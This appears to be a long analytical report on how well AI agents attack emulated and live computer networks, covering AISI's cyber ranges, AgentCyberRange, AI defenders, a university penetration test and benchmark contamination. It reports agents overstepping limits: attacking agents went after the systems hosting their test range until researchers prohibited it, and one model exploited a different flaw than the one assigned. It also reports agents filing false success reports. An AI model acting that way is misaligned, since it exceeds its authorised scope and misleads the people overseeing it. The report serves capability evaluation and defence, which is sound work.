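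Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. If another tenfold increase added as many steps again, it would complete about 22, still ten short of the end.

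Counting steps overstates how close the agents came to success. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But Folkerts and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered only about 43% of the work. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

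### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the company range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed the attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run by any of the seven earlier models. AISI estimates here that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours, rather than 14, so these estimates are evidently rough.

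Completing an attack is a demanding test because a single obstacle the agent can't get past ends the attempt. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and the agent had one chance at each. It would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete 30% of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and a 98.4% chance to complete 60%. Real agents can retry, so these figures don't measure any model's reliability, but they show how a small improvement at each step can double the number of completed attacks.

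AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed the company range in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few runs, this is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck among the range's ordinary computers, so its failure was a poor measure of its skill with industrial equipment.

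AISI notes that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, even if the developer gives a later version the same name.

Shorter tests had become too easy by then. AISI also uses narrower tasks, which each test a few skills in isolation. Mythos Preview completed the six longest, which would each take a human expert at least eight hours, on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI also expected ranges without defences to stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and it started building harder ranges.

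| Model | The Last Ones (company) | Cooling Tower (industrial) | Zero Energy (hardened company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, August 2024 to February 2026 | None | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
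| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

The table shows complete attacks, and a dash means AISI's reports give no result. No model in it has a result on both Zero Energy and an older range, so the table doesn't show how much harder Zero Energy is. AISI calls it significantly harder but can't quantify the difference, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### A hardened network with no planted way in

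Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It is an emulated network because its virtual machines run real Windows software, though press reports call it simulated. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Zorz reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on its machines.

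AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models could discover an attack path that nobody had planted. Such a test is harder to pass and more informative. A range with a planted path always has a solution, as do the networks from the NASimJax generator, whereas an agent on Zero Energy could have searched for days with no guarantee that a path existed.

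Each model's goal was to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows machines. It had no advice on how to do this, no login details for the network and no internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9, AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

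GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI had allowed on the older, easier company range. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model needed less than 40% of the time and money. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

Some press coverage compared that five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it. A more useful comparison would be with the time a skilled human team needs to attack the same network.

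AISI calls the models' hypothesis-testing and tool-building "original and experimental security research", and says it had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

Other tests showed a much smaller difference between the models than Zero Energy, where one succeeded in every completed run and the other in none. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100% of individual network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94%. An evaluator who saw only those scores would have thought the two models about equally good at attacking networks.

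Irregular also concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so this doesn't necessarily contradict AISI. Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating, and Thesis9 links them to the second condition. The results provide much less evidence about the first, since Zero Energy is one network belonging to a fictional company.

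### The conditions behind the result

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI later launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra checks on anyone who wanted broader access. The scores therefore measure the models' abilities without these safeguards, rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

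AISI intended the models to compromise the network's outward-facing machines before they could reach protected internal systems, but a router misconfiguration let them skip that stage. AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. All the successes on Zero Energy are therefore evidence about moving through a hardened network from inside, not about breaking into one. The error probably doesn't explain the difference between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed.

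This is also true of AISI's older ranges, where the attacker already had access to the network. Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will separately test a starting point outside the network and one inside it.

Automated security software ran on the machines in Zero Energy, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them, so it did not test evasion, or avoiding detection. Irregular's results suggest that this omission matters, because the newer model had hardly improved at evasion. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

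AISI had switched off a group of built-in Windows protections because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, and the systems had no patches from September 2026 or later. If AISI had turned on every protection and updated the systems, the models might have found another way in, but these runs can't show whether they would have.

The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI calls a network without cloud services "unusual today". A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so its size could have made the attack harder or easier. The goal was also narrow. The models had to gain administrative control, which is a serious breach, but they didn't have to stay in the network, steal anything or disrupt the company's work.

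The result still matters. Every time they had the chance to finish, two models got through a network that experts had designed to resist attack, though this was only one network.

### Eight networks instead of one

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on eight emulated company networks. Each network had between 15 and 23 internal machines. Of the 156 machines in total, 43 lay on an intended attack route and the other 113 were decoys. Software checked which machines an agent had really taken over, so an agent could earn credit for part of a network.

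An agent began with only the address of an entry point and had to spread as far as it could. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed. "Any of three" counts a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | First attempt | Average of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
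| Qwen-3.7-Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 was clearly the best. Qwen-3.7-Max was second on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.7 was second on the average. The models ran in different scaffolds, so the scores don't isolate the models' own abilities. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials, which Liu and colleagues left out of its score.

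Results varied even more between networks. On some ranges the best agents took over almost everything, and on others they got no further than the entry point. An evaluator who used only one of these eight ranges could have judged the same agent highly dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on the range. The Astra models had a perfect record on Zero Energy, but that network may likewise have suited them better than another hardened network would have.

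GPT-5.5's 31.7% is the share of tasks it completed across eight networks. It measures something different from the model's similar success rate on The Last Ones, where it completed the whole attack on a single network in three of ten attempts.

The AgentCyberRange scores are also low partly because the agents had little time. Each task ended after 500 steps or two hours, and GPT-5.5 used 85 minutes on average. A two-hour limit would have stopped even the fastest successful run on Zero Energy before it was halfway through. AISI found that agents keep improving as they use more tokens, so the models would probably have scored higher with higher limits. All six models are now older, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best agents could do on these networks today.

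This study also tested easier versions of the tasks, in which the prompt included a map of the network or details of its weaknesses. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Some of its failures therefore came from having to discover an unfamiliar network. But it still failed more than half the tasks with the hints, so much of its difficulty lay in carrying out an attack, whether or not the network was familiar.

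The failures fit both explanations. Agents wasted steps on machines with no usable weakness, which someone who knew the network would have ignored. They also failed to search machines they had taken over for information that would have led them further, a mistake that a map of the network alone wouldn't prevent.

Some of the ranges had defences, including decoy services that record intruders and, in a few cases, an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity. The attacking agents sometimes got past antivirus software, but they repeatedly triggered the decoys and left alerts for defenders to find.

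A separate set of tasks covers getting in from outside, the stage that Zero Energy's setup error removed. Agents looked for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of them per attempt, or 33.0% with more concrete hints. The detection rate fell with distance from the starting page, from 35% for vulnerabilities two interactions away to 11% for those six away.

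The 16.1% score understates the risk to an organisation, because an attacker doesn't need to find every weakness. Across three attempts, GPT-5.5 found at least one vulnerability in 12 of the 15 applications. That second figure overstates the risk, since not every vulnerability would let an attacker into the network behind the application.

### What "unseen" means for a language model

The models had never seen the Zero Energy network and had no practice runs on it, so their success there counts as zero-shot transfer. Many of its parts were still familiar, because it ran widely used Windows software. Internet access was off, so the models had to rely on what they already knew, the tools on their starting machine and whatever they could work out. The prompted language model in NetSecGame also succeeded without practice, though on a far simpler network. Both results support the conclusion that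 these agents do not need to train on the network they attack.

That is a major difference from CyGIL's agent, which had to practise on its target. It also means an organisation can't assume it is safe just because no attacker has been able to practise on a copy of its network.

Nobody outside the companies can yet say how much of the models' performance comes from practice on *similar* networks. Some developers do train models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, on security tasks. Newer models have very likely had such practice too, but the scores on Zero Energy don't show how much or what it involved.

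OpenAI's public statements about the Astra models mostly cover how dangerous the models are and when they will help. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its restrictions, and to refuse more readily when a user may be high-risk. The system card for the GPT-6.2 models, a document describing their abilities and risks, gives their Critical rating and explains who can use the more permissive version, according to Thesis9. Neither document includes information on whether a model practised on Windows company networks before AISI tested it on one.

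Public research shows that language-model agents can be trained on security tasks. *RangeFactory* (2026), a paper on building multi-machine cyber ranges at scale, cites two projects that do this, Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo. A developer who can generate many ranges for testing can also generate them for training. To learn how far the resulting skill carries over, researchers would have to report scores on both tasks like those in training and held-out tasks.

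Without such scores, the unseen-network gap can't be calculated for the Astra models. AISI's tests measure only the success rate on a new network. Not knowing the gap matters less here than it would for an RL agent, because someone judging the danger to a hospital mainly wants to know the success rate on new networks.

The contribution of earlier practice is a different quantity:

contribution of cyber practice = success rate with it − success rate of the same model without it

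Measuring how much cyber training contributed would take two versions of a model that differ only in that training. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't help, because they differ in many other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, but its cyber training could have contributed five percentage points or 95, depending on whether a version without it would have succeeded 95% or 5% of the time.

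*AgentCyberRange* can partly test whether agents rely on recalling vulnerabilities from their training. Of its 110 web vulnerabilities, 56 were already public when Liu and colleagues built the tasks, so a model might have read about them during training. Another 18 were real but undisclosed, and 36 were made for the benchmark. If agents succeeded much more often on the public vulnerabilities than on others of similar difficulty, that would suggest they rely heavily on recall. They can't have relied on it entirely, because they also found real vulnerabilities that the designers hadn't known about, including some in popular software.

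This kind of comparison becomes less reliable over time. Liu and colleagues have published their tasks so that others can repeat the tests, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model released a year after publication may have trained on the same eight networks, even if models released before publication had not. AISI's company range isn't public, which lowers that risk but makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

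The answer would affect what developers can do about the danger. If the models succeed mostly because of general ability, leaving attack practice out of training would do little to restrain future models. If they succeed mostly because they practised on similar networks, developers could make models less dangerous by leaving that practice out, and the models might also do worse on networks unlike the ones they practised on. Even then, their abilities wouldn't necessarily be narrow, because practice across enough different networks could produce skills that carry over widely, as Simon and colleagues hope for RL agents.

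## How far range results carry to working organisations' networks

An agent that can take over an unfamiliar range may still fail against the network of a hospital or bank, which has defenders, users, cloud services and years of undocumented changes. Most ranges have few or none of these, and on AISI's earlier ranges, setting off alerts carried no penalty.

Each of these differences could make a live network harder or easier to attack.

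| Difference | How it can hinder an attacker | How it can help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who respond | They can cut off access during the attack | Their own tools and accounts are extra targets |
| Users | They may notice something odd and report it | An attacker can deceive them, and some reuse passwords |
| Cloud services | Large providers usually patch their systems quickly | Staff have more accounts and keys to leave exposed |
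| Undocumented history | There are more dead ends to search | Old software and forgotten machines may be easy to break into |

Defenders are the only one of the four that should clearly make an attack harder overall, and the only one whose effect researchers have measured by testing the same attacker with and without it.

### Defenders who respond

Attacking a whole network takes many actions, and each gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. If an attack takes 500 actions and each has an independent 0.5% chance of alerting defenders, the chance that it goes unnoticed is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%.

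According to Martin, the NCSC says the AI attack software now in use is noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that later versions may be stealthier.

Noticing an attack only helps if someone then stops it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. In the first tests, the attacker, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect tokens that the researchers had placed on the machines.

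| Defence | Tokens taken on a 6-machine network | Tokens taken on a 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros on the larger network are less impressive than they look, because the defending agents changed the firewall settings so drastically that nobody could reach any of the servers. Those settings stop the staff from working as well as stopping an attacker.

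*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a fairer contest, in which defending agents earned points for keeping services running as well as for preventing intrusions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between attackers and defenders in that contest. This suggests that defence is harder when the defender can't switch everything off, though it doesn't prove that the two sides were equally good.

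Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic ranges that aren't public. On a company network with no defender, the attacker took full control of 11 of the 13 machines it found in about four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took six machines in about 12 hours and still gained control of the system that manages the company's accounts. The defender had left the monitoring system poorly secured, which helped the attacker recover.

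When a smaller model defended the same network, it detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. But it later locked itself out, and the attacker again took control of 11 machines.

The other range was a military exercise. The attacker took over all 16 machines it found when nobody defended them and none when an AI agent did. But it had about 48 hours over five sessions on the undefended network, while the defended runs lasted seven hours or less. In its first four-hour session on the undefended network, it took over only three machines, so the defender's effect was probably closer to saving three machines than 16.

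Even that may give the defender too much credit. The smaller model also lost no machines in the military exercise, although it put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure in that run mainly to protections already in place.

The researchers report that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The upper figure represents six of the 11 machines on the company range. These figures leave out the less effective defences. Protecting a single machine in the 30-machine network barely changed the result, and the smaller model saved no machines when it defended the company range. The researchers also ran each defended set-up on the two realistic ranges only once, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the smaller model.

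Their defenders had advantages that a real security team might lack, including a 30-minute head start and complete, accurate information about the network. Many organisations also aren't ready to let AI agents defend them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A range with a fast AI defender could therefore be harder to attack than many working organisations, though a skilled human team might do better than either of these models.

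### Users and undocumented history

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* includes old systems, monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and simulated employees, some warier than others. Most ranges leave these out. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular reports that Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. These features didn't stop Astra, but an overall average can't show whether the employees made its task harder or easier. Irregular accepts that no simulation can perfectly copy the people and defences in a working organisation.

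Old software and forgotten settings help attackers who can find them. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that attackers can now exploit weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" on a new scale. The NCSC puts some of the blame on "tech on the cheap" in its *Cyber chief* announcement.

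Agents don't always find such weaknesses, even when they are easy to exploit. SC Media describes a study in which AI agents solved nine of ten set challenges, but one agent failed to find an exposed management page after an hour and about 500 tool calls. A human analyst found it and gained full access in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents tend to repeat methods that have already failed, whereas people are better at changing their approach. But the NCSC describes the agents in recent attacks as exhaustive searchers, so this limitation may apply only to some agents or may be disappearing.

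A network's history can also include earlier attacks. When Sperisen and colleagues tested AI agents at RAND, one agent saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. An attacker may get the same help from an organisation that has only partly cleaned up after a break-in. In a test, such leftovers can make the second agent look more capable than it is.

### People and agents on the same challenges

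RAND's agents attempted challenges that had defeated most of the people who tried them. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran the human trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). They randomly assigned 157 people, who were novices or had some technical skill, to work with or without AI chatbots. The participants attempted three multi-stage attacks.

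Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals were one reason AI didn't help more, since half of the people with access had a model refuse to answer at least once.

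Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People had up to eight hours for the harder ones.

The agents used newer models than the participants had and could act directly instead of advising a person, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. It also doesn't compare the agents with professional attackers, because the trial deliberately recruited less skilled people.

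Sperisen and colleagues infer that unskilled people may soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. That is plausible for an unmonitored system with a known weakness, because the challenges were much like that. We can infer little from them about an organisation that would notice the attack and respond.

RAND wants tests with active defenders because, once agents solve every passive challenge, more passive challenges can't show which agents are most dangerous. Slater told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

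### What "fully hardened" means

Irregular's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra used real products instead of an invented company. The targets, described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, include phones, databases, online services and networks, all with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants a weakness or tells the model where to look. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

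| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular predicted how difficult each challenge would be, and the predictions weren't very accurate. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. The label "Hard" is therefore weak evidence that a target is well protected.

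GPT-6 Astra also discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system. These findings carry over to live networks more directly than success on a range, because the same flaws exist wherever an organisation runs the affected versions. But Irregular had turned off one of a browser's main protections before the model attacked it, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over a browser with normal settings.

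Irregular's assessment doesn't define the "fully hardened targets" that GPT-6 Astra failed to break into, though the phrase may refer to the Elite challenges.

That failure is compatible with the model's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range, because hardening a product is different from hardening a network. A product is hard to attack if its maker has removed most of its flaws and limited the damage the rest can do. A network connects many products, and even if every product is sound, an attacker may get through because of how people set up accounts and permissions. On Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' company range, the attacker that faced no defender took its 11 machines without exploiting any software flaw.

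The time allowed may also have differed. GPT-6 Astra usually needed more than 40 hours on Zero Energy, so a shorter limit could have turned its successes into failures. An organisation therefore cannot tell from the word "hardened" alone whether its own defences would hold.

### A test on a working university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative published test on a live network. It compared AI agents with ten paid professionals on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The agents and professionals all started with a student's level of access and looked for vulnerabilities. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours, and scored the first ten hours of work by the longest-running agents.

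Each participant's score was

total score = sum, over all vulnerabilities found, of (technical complexity + severity)

Severity scores ranged from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. Participants also got more credit for exploiting a vulnerability than for only confirming it existed.

| Participant | Submissions | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
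| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, a scaffold in which one agent directs many others. Its better version beat nine of the ten professionals. That version's nine valid findings earned a severity score of 54. They could have earned at most 45 points if none were critical, so at least three must have been critical.

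About 34% of the submissions from the five agents in the table were invalid, compared with about 3% of the professionals'. In one false report, ARTEMIS said it had logged in when the server had sent it back to the login page. False reports waste a client's time in a penetration test. They matter less to a criminal, who can try something else, although every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

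The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS but 19.4 in CyAgent. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and the third got stuck while exploring the network. ARTEMIS had no refusals, even though it used the same models as the two that refused.

Some results show that a network's age can help one attacker and stop another. Six of the professionals found a weakness in a modern server, but none found the same weakness in an older one, because their browsers refused to open its outdated page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server because they worked from the command line. But ARTEMIS missed a critical weakness that eight of the professionals found, because it struggled with the graphical interface.

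Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble recognising vulnerabilities than exploiting them. But more detailed hints didn't always help, perhaps because the agent had only one attempt at each level of detail.

This is good evidence that agents can find serious weaknesses among thousands of real machines that nobody set up as a test. It is much weaker evidence about a defended organisation, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The rules also prohibited deceiving users and attacking cloud providers. The test therefore included one difference between ranges and working networks, the university's undocumented history, but largely left out the other three.

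The ten-hour limit probably held the agents back, since Lin and colleagues say most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher. The scores can't be compared directly with results from Zero Energy, because the goal was to find separate vulnerabilities rather than take over the whole network.

### No direct comparison between ranges and live networks

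The NCSC has confirmed that organisations in several sectors have reported incidents involving AI attack agents. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. These cases can't provide a success rate because nobody has counted the failed attempts.

No published study appears to have scored the same agents on cyber ranges and on live networks and correlated the scores, as Kadian and colleagues did for robots in simulation and in a real room. Lin and colleagues come closest, because three of the agents they tested on a live university network also have scores on Cybench, a set of separate hacking challenges. In CyAgent, GPT-5 solved 45.9% of the challenges and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35%, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the university network. In ARTEMIS, GPT-5 solved only slightly more of the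 challenges than in CyAgent (48.6%), but it scored nearly three times as high on the university network.

Lin and colleagues suggest that ARTEMIS mainly improves planning over a long attack, which short challenges hardly test. A range that takes many hours might predict live results better. But Cybench isn't a range, and three agents are far too few to calculate a useful correlation.

A proper comparison would be difficult to run. Researchers can reset a range for each agent, but a live network keeps changing, and they can't responsibly leave its weaknesses unfixed so that the next agent gets the same test. An agent that went beyond its target on a live network could also harm people who had never agreed to the test. When defenders blocked Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacking agents on a range, some of the agents attacked the systems running it, until the researchers explicitly prohibited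 this.

Lin and colleagues propose building replicas of live environments that researchers can run repeatedly. A replica could preserve old machines and forgotten settings while giving every agent the same starting point. It would still need realistic users and defenders, and researchers would have to check its scores against results from the original network before relying on it.

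## How evaluations should separate training environments from test networks

Nobody has yet checked cyber range scores against results on live networks, so a score's value depends heavily on how evaluators set up the test. A high score is better evidence of general skill if the test network has little in common with the agent's training environments.

### Degrees of separation

The table lists five ways to separate a test target from training, roughly from weakest to strongest.

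| Test target | What a success rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator, new random seed | Replaying a fixed answer | Reliance on whatever the seed leaves unchanged |
| Same generator, new settings | Reliance on one size or layout setting | Reliance on the generator's own rules |
| Network by another designer | Reliance on one designer's habits or mistakes | Having read about that network or practised on it |
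| Target newer than the training data | Recall of that target | Recall of similar, older targets |
| Private range | Recall of that range, if it has stayed private | Practice on similar networks |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so a new seed rearranges the same components. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether language models can exploit known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Its grader runs each exploit several times with the contents of memory in different places, so an exploit that relies on fixed addresses fails. Janisch and colleagues shuffle labels in networks for a similar purpose. But if every network from a generator has the same three subnets, testing with a new seed won't reveal that the agent has memorised them.

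Simon and colleagues changed their network generator's settings to test agents on connection densities that none had trained on. The generator still guaranteed that every network had a solution, and an agent could have learned to rely on that.

Testing on a network built by another designer removes this kind of shared assumption, along with shared mistakes such as the faulty firewall rules in NASim that agents learned to depend on. But the new network may be easier or harder than the training networks, as it was for Acuto and colleagues' defenders, so evaluators can't attribute a change in score to unfamiliarity alone.

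A language model may have trained on a published description of a test network, even one built by another designer. Testers can avoid this by using targets that first appeared after the model's training data ends. That cutoff has to cover all training, including any reinforcement learning after pretraining. These targets may not remain suitable for later models, which may train on them.

A private range can last longer. One example is Zero Energy, which also came from an outside designer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another private test, SRE-Bench, in which models work out what compiled programs do without seeing the source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the tasks at the first attempt, so a strongly separated test doesn't always produce a low score. But outsiders can't inspect a private test for mistakes. It may also become less private with use, because testing a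 model that runs on its developer's servers sends a record of the test through those servers.

The order in the table is only rough, because a private network made by the same generator as the training networks could be a weaker test than a public network that someone else built.

An agent that fails when only the seed changes is very brittle, but one that fails on a private range may simply have met a hard network. Success on a private range is much stronger evidence that an agent generalizes than success on a new seed, which shows little.

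### The ExploitBench rebuild

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how far a score can fall when the targets are new. ExploitBench tests only the ability to exploit software flaws, not to attack a whole network. Its public version contains 41 known flaws that a model may have read about in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built a second version "due to contamination concerns", meaning concerns that test material had entered the training data. The second version uses 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

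The scores come from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Public version | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Memorised answers could explain some of Astra's 61-point drop. OpenAI says the public score "may be artificially inflated", and describes a task in which Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. Remembering old flaws is a useful skill against organisations that haven't patched their software, but less useful against software that is up to date.

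The new items may also be harder. The public version runs V8 outside a full browser, while the new one includes official Chrome releases. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to take control, so a score of 100% may be impossible. If five could not be exploited this way, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Astra's 39% would be about half of that.

The scoring seems to have changed too. On the public version, a model gets full credit for an item if any of five attempts takes control of the program, and partial credit for progress towards that. For the new version, OpenAI reports only how often the model took control. This is probably a success rate per attempt, not the share of the 20 items solved, because that share would be a multiple of 5% and the reported scores are 39.0% and 5.5%. Both scores would fit an average over ten attempts per item, with 78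 and 11 successes out of 200.

This difference in scoring could explain most of the drop or none of it. If Astra had an independent 39% chance of solving each item on each attempt, it would solve about 92% of the items at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92). But if it always solved the same 39% of items and never solved the rest, it would still solve only 39% in five attempts.

Astra's result on another public benchmark, ExploitGym, also suggests that strict scoring matters. ExploitGym uses 869 challenges based on known flaws, gives no partial credit, and checks that the model exploited the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, close to its score on the new ExploitBench, even though it could have read about many of the flaws used in ExploitGym.

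OpenAI could remove the scoring difference by scoring both versions of ExploitBench in the same way. To separate memorised answers from harder items, it could then compare Astra with a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public:

effect of memorising ≈ (old score − new score, for the newer model) − (old score − new score, for the older model)

Suppose the older model scores 50% on the old items and 30% on the new ones. It can't have memorised either set, so the new items are about 20 points harder for it. If the newer model falls from 95% to 40%, the extra difficulty would explain 20 points of its 55-point drop, and the other 35 might come from memorising. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is unlikely if either model scores close to 0% or 100%.

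GPT-5.6 Sol can serve as the older model only if it was trained before the public flaws were disclosed, and OpenAI doesn't say that it was. Sol's 73-point drop could therefore come from memorisation, harder items or both.

Another option is to rate each item's difficulty in advance and compare old and new items with similar ratings. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method of this kind for multi-stage attacks. The people who write a test rate how hard each step would be for a human, before any AI system attempts it, and colleagues review the ratings. Each step gets a score for several skills, which the method combines as follows:

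step score = ln[Σ e^(cᵢ) − (n − 1)]

Here cᵢ is the difficulty score for skill *i* and n is the number of skills. The hardest skill largely determines the result. A step that scores 3.0 for developing an exploit, 1.9 for avoiding detection and 0 for everything else gets 3.2 overall. Two attacks can have the same total for very different reasons, so Irregular also publishes the scores for each step.

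A task's difficulty for humans is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for models. Irregular's predictions for its own FrontierCyber challenges were not very accurate, so matching old and new items by their ratings would reduce differences in difficulty but not eliminate them.

During the new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorised, so the 39% score shouldn't be read as a sign that it mostly relies on memory. The published figures show that the public score was a poor guide to performance on the new version, but not why.

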